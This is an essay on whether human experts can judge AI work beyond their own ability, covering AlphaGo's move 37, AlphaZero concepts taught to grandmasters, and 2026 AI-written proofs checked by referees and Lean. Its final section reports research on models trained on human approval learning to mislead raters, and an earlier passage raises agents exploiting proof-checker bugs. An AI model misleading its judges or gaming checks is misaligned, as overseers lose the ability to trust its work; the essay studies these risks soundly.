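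Fan Hui, the European champion, also found the move odd at first. By his own account, he needed about ten seconds to see how it worked with the stones AlphaGo already had on the board, and then thought it was beautiful. He is the best example of someone recognising without help that the move was good, but he had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and had advised its developers since, so he knew that its strange moves were often good.

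AlphaGo won about three hours later, and opinions changed quickly. The same day, Anders Kierulf, who makes Go software, called move 37 creative in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016) and pointed out that it made sense of two earlier moves and ended up with about 10 points of territory. By then he had seen the rest of the game, heard professional commentary and learned who won, so we can't tell which of these persuaded him.

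Later verdicts relied on engines. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) describes how Fan, Gu and another top professional, Zhou Ruiyang, reviewed the match with access to AlphaGo's own assessments. KataGo, a program by a different developer, provided a more independent check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after another exchange of moves.

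### Why one famous move proves little

People remember move 37, as they remember the famous rejected novels, because experts doubted it and it succeeded. Such cases don't show how often professionals misjudge a strong program's surprising moves. AlphaGo also lost the fourth game of the match, so distrusting its moves was sometimes right.

It is also not certain that the move was beyond the best human players. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports AlphaGo's estimate that a human would play it one time in 10,000. That still leaves some chance of a human playing it, and the estimate doesn't measure whether people could appreciate the move.

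Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, describe a 2006 chess game in which commentators ridiculed the program Deep Fritz for moving a rook about like a duffer. It later became clear that the manoeuvre had provoked weaknesses around world champion Vladimir Kramnik's king, which let the program attack on the other side of the board.

But professionals recognised the quality of some machine play at once. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue built up an advantage against Garry Kasparov and then denied him any counterplay. Kasparov was so impressed that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years. He recognised that the play was good but wrongly believed a machine could not have produced it. The difference may be that Deep Blue's plan was good by standards grandmasters already used, while Deep Fritz's rook moves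 and AlphaGo's shoulder hit broke them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the knowledge that normally makes experts better judges can also stop them from seeing an unusual move. Gobet and two colleagues gave strong chess players positions where a familiar solution came to mind first but a better one existed. The familiar idea made the better one hard to see, and the players performed about one standard deviation worse than a control group.

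A proper test would show players of different strengths an unlabelled mix of engine moves and plausible weaker ones, and count how often they preferred the engine's. Nobody seems to have published such a test using moves beyond the best human players. In the closest study, grandmasters were asked to find such moves themselves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that humans didn't have and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

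AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and its search compares many possible continuations. Schut's team took the continuation that the search rated best and some that it rated lower, and looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that was higher for the best one at every step. If each list had only three numbers, the best continuation might pass through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and a worse one through (2, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 2). Putting all the weight on the second number separates the two, since 5 and 6 are both greater than 4. The team called such a set of weights a *concept*. It may correspond to a chess idea, but the method doesn't name or explain it.

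Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on a few positions illustrating the concept, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than the patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

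About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. The second filter shows that an idea is unusual in human games, but some people might still understand it.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in positions illustrating three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

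| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster a gain of 6%, but its own counts work out at 9 points.)

Before the lesson, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time. Not finding the move doesn't show that they would have failed to recognise it. But an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move and rejected it, which was a misjudgement by AlphaZero's standard.

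In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This apparent waste of time drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square. A strong player can follow all this after seeing the continuation, but the first bishop move alone gives little hint of it.

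The evidence that the grandmasters learned something general is fairly weak. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because gains that vary this much between concepts would give a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the average gain is probably not due to luck alone, but almost half of the total gain came from one grandmaster.

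The study also had no comparison group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut's team accept both possibilities, though they think players this experienced look for strange moves anyway. Another group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If they had improved just as much, the specific concepts would not have mattered.

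### How professional Go changed

There is much more evidence from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo gave its own choice a 54% chance of winning and the human's move 51%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

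The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AI, a move that left a known sequence scored 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points. Either professionals had become better at telling good new moves from bad ones, or they had checked their new moves with an engine at home.

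Shin and colleagues tested whether players were just reciting memorised engine moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 too, even though about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before by move 21. Players' replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the engine's line. So professionals seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, and the rules don't let them consult an engine during professional games.

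Access to the programs seems to have mattered more than seeing their games. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of play stayed roughly level until a free engine came out in 2017, a year after the match with Lee, and then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more. Korean professionals without access to such an engine during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Part of the reason may be that professionals in 2016 had only a few of AlphaGo's games to study. An engine also lets players try the move they would have preferred and see what goes wrong with it, which they can't do with a printed game.

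Shin's team also noticed that the quality of the first ten moves seemed to rise slightly in the 1980s and then fall again. They suggest, only as a possibility, that players found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't appreciate their value. If so, the whole profession wrongly rejected those openings, and nobody could detect the mistake for more than thirty years.

AI also changed which moves players were willing to reject. DeepMind (2017) quotes Zhou Ruiyang as saying that, after AlphaGo, "no move is impossible to play anymore." In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's 20th move in one game is not a misprint. This openness should lead players to reject fewer good moves, but those who no longer trust their old reasons for rejecting moves will also accept more bad ones unless they find new reasons.

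### Recognising, understanding and deferring

You can come to accept a move you wouldn't have played in three ways. You can recognise without help that it is better, you can understand why it is better after someone shows you the continuation, or you can defer to the engine that chose it because that engine wins.

Recognizing a strong move without help is clearly a form of judging. The commentators failed to do this with move 37 and Deep Fritz's rook, at least in the first few minutes. These failures fit the view that judging work takes the skill to produce it, but Kasparov's reaction to Deep Blue shows that observers don't always fail.

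Understanding a move only after an explanation still counts as judging it if the judge could also have rejected it. A referee who reads a proof gets the reasoning along with the result, and nobody thinks this disqualifies the verdict. But a chess continuation is a much less complete argument than a proof, because it only shows what happens if the opponent replies as the engine expects. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next three moves each, and a strong player dismisses nearly all of them by instinct, which AlphaGo's move 37 showed to be unreliable.

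Schut's team showed the grandmasters only AlphaZero's best continuations, and the grandmasters knew the source, so we don't know how often they would reject a bad one. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they might have said the same about a plausible line with a hidden flaw. Their improvement on new positions is better evidence of understanding than their praise. To test their judgement, someone would have to mix sound continuations with subtly unsound ones and ask them which were which.

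Someone who believes that move 37 was good because KataGo rates it highly has judged KataGo's reliability rather than the move itself. They have excellent grounds for trusting KataGo over any human. After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He could learn that from the results without understanding any of the program's moves.

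A player who only defers to the engine cannot notice when it is wrong. Gobet and Sala recount that the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. It must therefore have been making mistakes that a stronger program could exploit but the best humans could not.

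## Human experts checking AI-produced mathematics in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians received hundreds of AI-written proofs, many for statements that people had been trying to prove for decades. These proofs are a good test of whether people can judge work beyond the ability of anyone in their field. Unlike a Go engine's move, a proof comes with an argument that experts can check.

### OpenAI's October release

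On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover about one in eleven of them.

With so many failures, the reliability of the release depends heavily on how well someone separates them from the successes. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600 or so problems, a check that missed only 1% of the wrong proofs would have let about 36 of them into the release.

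*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's claim to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the problems were on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Others may have stayed open because few people had tried them, so mathematicians might have been able to solve some of them. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are usually the easiest to check because the judge just has to confirm that one object contradicts the conjecture.

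One of the most striking results was about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. Before October, mathematicians knew that these zeros had real parts between 0 and 1 but could rule out little more than a narrowing region at each edge. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

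OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026).

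That makes 17 of 722 papers, or 2.4%. The share with mistakes is presumably higher, since specialists had seen the papers for only a few days. Leech and his colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in frontier research.

OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts (about 42%) in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Kevin Buzzard noted on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because all three were withdrawn because of a single mistake, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

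About 420 papers were left for people to check by reading. If each took a referee 40 hours, roughly the middle of the range that journal editors gave Geist and colleagues, checking them all would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Hundreds of mathematicians could share the work, but only a few could referee any particular paper.

Buzzard told The Verge that his colleagues could read work that might be wrong, wait for others to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. A referee can send a badly written paper back to its author, but judges could not send these write-ups back to the model that wrote them, because OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so judges had little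 besides the text for the rest.

The papers also depend on each other. One proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, so a referee who finds no mistake in it has shown only that the theorem follows from those results, which somebody else has to check.

### The First Proof rounds

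First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that someone has solved but whose solutions are not yet published. People in the field can therefore find the answers, even when a particular grader could not have.

The verdicts in the February pilot were uncertain. OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". After consulting experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably right. It had initially believed another was correct but changed its mind, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, points out that the organisers never officially verified the February results.

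For First Proof's second round, in June, ten mathematicians each supplied a problem from their own research. The organizers paid experts to grade the AI answers and brought the graders together at Harvard for two days. Refereeing a proof normally takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The graders counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is roughly what journals mean by "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were so close to this line that the reported scores were ranges. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven out of ten.

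In October thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University and graded anonymised answers from five systems. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system did better to submit nothing than to bluff, and Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered. First Proof (2026) gives the scores and costs:

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Best system: problems solved, out of 10 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
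| OpenAI's model on its own: problems solved, out of 10 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Cost of running the best system | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| Cost of running OpenAI's model | $117 | $36 |

The October announcement also says that both systems solved two more problems than in June. That implies June scores of seven and five, so the organisers apparently passed the doubtful answers.

The graders found major errors in every answer from the fifth system, which used a freely downloadable model. They also gave a third of the best system's answers negative average scores for exposition.

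Thirty people working for two days is 60 working days, or 12 per system, while OpenAI's model answered all ten questions for $36. Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation may still hold when a person does both, but when a machine generates the work, human evaluation can easily cost more than generation.

These scores don't measure how often the graders were wrong. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the referees' reports, so anyone can count how often the referees disagreed. To measure the referees' accuracy, the organisers could slip in proofs with known mistakes, as Schroter and her colleagues did with medical papers.

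### What Lean settles

Lean takes a theorem written in a formal language and a proof that derives it from definitions and axioms. A small part of the program, called the *kernel*, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Checking a proof that no human could have found is no harder for the kernel than checking a student's exercise, though it may take longer.

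But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. For example, someone might translate "every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes" into Lean with "some" in place of "every". Then 11 = 3 + 3 + 5 would be a complete proof, and Lean would accept it. Most slips are harder to spot. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because the answer has to be a natural number too, so a formula that is right on paper can mean something else in the code.

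In the Xena post, Buzzard set out four tests for a theorem with AI-written Lean code:

- the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem;
- the code compiles, meaning that it runs through Lean without errors;
- the code proves exactly that statement, without changing any definitions along the way;
- the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

Only the first test needs someone who knows the subject, and other people can run the last three without understanding the proof. Lean therefore still requires human judgement, but mostly about the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The October result on the zeta function has a 199-page proof and a nine-line statement, which uses a definition of the function that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics.

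By mid-November nobody had run these tests systematically on the October release. But Buzzard had looked at what the code proved, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a passage from him about it. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. Buzzard thought the corollary was impressive but not the headline result.

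OpenAI had never claimed that all of the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspected that it had published some formalisations before finishing them. If his count is right, the Lean code verifies the main result of about 250 papers, or roughly a third of the release. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with Lean code would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of those papers.

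The problem gets worse when people without much expertise submit proofs in bulk. Left to Solve, a website that lists 45,232 open problems and invites visitors to have their AI agents try one, had counted 2,616 as solved by December 1. According to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), thousands of the submissions that the software accepted still needed human judgement, and reviewers had already classified many as answering the wrong question.

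A Lean proof can also be right while the paper it comes with is wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In that study, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the method in the written proof has to check that method separately.

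Bugs in a proof checker's kernel are a smaller but real worry. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people started to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent try this without being told to.

Lean's developers have long recommended running a proof through several checkers written by different people. This is like using several referees, but it is easier to get independent checks from programs than from mathematicians with similar graduate training. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that its own logic is sound.

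### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Breitner had just finished con-leche when people needed it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and found no comments.

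Alpöge also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to publish. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years. He said that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Nobody could referee the proof in the usual way, but people could run Buzzard's tests on it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files the same day. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files the proof used were identical to the official ones. This match ruled out a doctored definition in the library. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

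The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the four tests. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

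Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The verdicts came from the proof checkers rather than from Claude, which would have been judging its own work, and other people could run the same checks.

Mathematicians took about a day to establish that the most famous conjecture in their subject was true, using a proof that nobody understood from beginning to end. They deferred to the Lean kernel, much as people defer to KataGo when they trust its estimate of move 37. But KataGo can misjudge a position, while the Lean kernel checks every step of the proof and had no part in finding it.

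The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually easy case for the first test. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what it says, and the Lean version existed before the proof. Formalising a less famous conjecture often requires new definitions, and an AI system that writes both the definitions and the proof can easily make the same mistake in both.

### Whether a result is new and whether it matters

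Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced results on ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that a 249-page manuscript came with complete Lean proofs of all ten. The code contained no "sorry", the word that marks a skipped step.

Specialists then spent several days reading the paper. They found, Scientific American reported, that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Anyone who knew the recent literature could show that this was misleading without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

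OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described each result as resolving a problem or making substantial progress on it. Either description can fit a proof whose main idea comes from earlier work, so readers who want to know how far AI can go beyond human work also need to know how much of the idea had already been published. Human readers provided that information in August.

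The First Proof reviewers graded citations separately. They judged that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October had adequate citations, compared with seven of the best system's answers. After the June round, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that in a human's work one might call the missing citations plagiarism. Some of the answers in that round had copied sentences from earlier papers word for word, according to 王.

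Collins and Evans's account fits this part of judging better than it fits checking a proof. Someone who has spent years at a field's conferences may recognise a borrowed idea without being able to carry out the argument. They may also be able to judge whether a result will interest anyone, though that depends partly on what other people manage to do with it.

Judges can assess a result's importance more easily when it concerns a famous problem. Mathematicians had decided long ago that a zero-free strip for the zeta function would be important, so Kontorovich could say how good the October result was on the day it came out, without needing to understand the proof. It is much harder to assess the importance of an answer to a question nobody had asked, and AI systems could soon produce many such answers.

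Judging the method is harder than judging the theorem, even for a famous problem. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford thought the October results generally used existing techniques in ingenious ways. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, which would normally suggest that its method is useful, but the same model wrote those papers too.

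### Whether anyone needs to read the proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone doesn't make a theorem believable. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, and they tend to find mistakes as they do so. This takes attention, which is scarce. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored.

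They were arguing against the hope that programmers would one day prove their software correct. Such proofs, they said, would be so long and dull that nobody would read or discuss them, so the proofs would never earn the trust that mathematicians' proofs do. They also doubted that anyone could write down exactly what a large program was supposed to do.

The usual reply is that the social process of checking proofs is a poor way to find mistakes, and that a formal proof doesn't need it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) wrote that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". He had good reason to want a better check than human readers, because his own referees had given up checking his proof after four years.

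Harald Helfgott's proof about sums of three primes shows how slow readers can be. He announced it in 2013, and after he had fixed some problems the argument ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it got a formal proof only in November 2026. If the theorem was sound all along, a shortage of human attention was the main reason its confirmation took so long.

The same article gives some evidence of how many mistakes readers leave uncorrected. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages across many papers. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, about two per paper, all minor and fixable. Referees and later readers had missed them or not bothered to report them. The theorem was still right. De Millo and his co-authors would probably say that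 this is how the social process is supposed to work, since people had decades to find any error that would have invalidated such a heavily used theorem.

The Riemann proof is harder for them to explain. It is far too long to read and has no remarks to help a reader, exactly the kind of proof they thought nobody would trust, yet mathematicians trusted it within a day. They were right that people still had to agree on something. The certification relied on a definition that experts had discussed and on dozens of people reporting the same result, but those people agreed about a statement and a checking program, not about the argument.

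De Millo and his colleagues have a better case about what mathematicians want from a proof besides confirmation that the result is correct. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from November 20 by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof at the undigested end. Other mathematicians can use the theorem, but they can't yet apply the ideas in its proof to another problem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of formal proof, worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They warn that doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage.

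A September 2026 post on Computational Complexity observed that people were using Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. It also reported that one mathematician held back a result because Lean hadn't checked it yet. Authors have less reason to explain a proof once Lean has verified it and they have credit for the theorem.

Experts sometimes explain an AI's proof themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could not grow much faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number exceeds *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1, but it did not give the power. According to *OpenAI disproves the unit distance conjecture*, nine outside mathematicians verified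 the proof, and a companion paper explained it in a form that people could follow. A later paper showed that the power can be 1.014.

At a million points, *n* to the power 1.014 is only about 1.2 million, so the difference from Erdős's prediction is small unless *n* is enormous. But the improvement is good evidence that people understood the subject well enough to do more than approve the model's work. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to pass a similar test when they faced new positions. Mathematicians can come to understand work that was at first beyond them this way, though it took nine experts to check this one proof. If each of the roughly 420 October papers without a full Lean proof needed as many, they would require nearly 3,800 readings.

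AI may be able to do some of this reading too. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who believed he had proved the same hypothesis without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. They still had to decide whether the problems were real, but checking them is much less work than reading 940 pages to look for them.

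## Whether judges stay reliable when the author is trained to win approval

Wiles wanted Katz to find any gap in his proof, because a proof with a gap was no use to him. Most of the evidence on how well people judge work involves authors like him, who were trying to be right. Even the researchers who planted errors in medical papers wanted to see how many the referees would find, so they had no reason to pick errors that referees tend to miss.

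Some authors are trained to win the judge's approval, as models are in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters approve of sound answers and also of one kind of unsound answer, training will favour both, and the unsound kind may be easier to produce. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive people.

### Fifty attempts at one judge

Suppose a judge passes 5% of flawed answers. If a producer can draw 50 independent flawed answers and submit any that would pass, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To bring that chance back down to 5%, the judge would have to pass only about one flawed answer in 1,000.

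The damage depends on how many questions the producer can't answer. Suppose it has sound answers to 50 questions, which the judge always passes, and only flawed answers to another 50:

| Flawed answers it can draw per question | Chance that at least one passes | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |

The judge is equally careful in every row. If the 50 answers were versions of the same mistake, they would mostly pass or fail together, and the producer would gain less from producing so many. But a model in training can learn from the answers that passed and produce more like them, so its later attempts are more likely to pass than random draws.

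Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a 2026 experiment in selecting solutions for a judge's approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely each was to be right. On ten programming problems, picking the judge's favourite from a larger batch raised the judge's rating but gave a correct program less often. On a set of abstract puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selecting for approval can therefore help when the judge's favourites are more likely to be correct, though the main experiments used only 28 questions.

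### A physicist who invented his data

People have also tailored work to their judges. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of breakthroughs in electronics made from organic materials. In 2001 his name appeared on a new paper about every eight days, and *Science* and *Nature* published many of the most exciting ones after expert review.

In 2002 Lydia Sohn of Princeton noticed that two of Schön's experiments, run at very different temperatures, had identical random noise in their graphs. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper. Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford, which examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks, and he said he had deleted his raw data to save disk space. *Science* retracted eight of his papers and *Nature* retracted seven.

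Referees ask whether a paper's methods are suitable and whether its conclusions follow from its data, but they normally assume that the experiments took place. Schön's referees didn't have his raw data, and repeating his experiments would have taken months. Each referee was also reading only one paper, while the best evidence of fraud came from comparing several. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct, so even people who worked with him had not realised what he was doing.

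According to Eugenie Samuel Reich's book *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), Schön shaped his data to fit what his colleagues expected. An expert's sense of what is plausible normally helps to catch mistakes, but it is much less useful against someone who makes false results look plausible. The case shows that good referees can repeatedly pass invented results when the review process assumes the author is honest, though one famous fraud doesn't show how often this happens.

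### Training a model on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether something similar happens to AI models in training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked.

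Real people were too slow and expensive to rate every answer during training, so Wen's team used automatic stand-ins. For the stories, these were models that imitated human ratings, either of arguments about the same kind of question or of chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, since the raters mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. Real raters then judged answers from before and after the training:

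| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Flawed answers accepted before | Flawed answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before the models' training, so they weren't being lazy.

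The raters had a hard job. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before the training, raters judging the stories were right only slightly more often than chance, so we can't infer much from these results about a judge who has several days.

The training itself had a bigger problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The model received only the beginning of each story, and in roughly 87% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The stand-in for the raters was given no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was true.

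Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chatbot ratings, using full stories and a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as approval rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human raters.

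Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that raters in a hurry can't check a long text either, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. The first point is a fair defence of the stand-in, but it doesn't justify giving the model questions it couldn't answer, because training could then only make its answers more persuasive.

The raters' error rates still show that people accept many more wrong answers when the arguments for them are better, but the rates are weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval produces such arguments. Chandna's team accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice.

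### Giving the judge a critic

The usual reply to these worries is that judges can get help. One kind is critique assistance, Leike's idea of having AI systems look for flaws, which people then confirm or dismiss. He worked on two early tests of it at OpenAI.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had deliberately added to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise.

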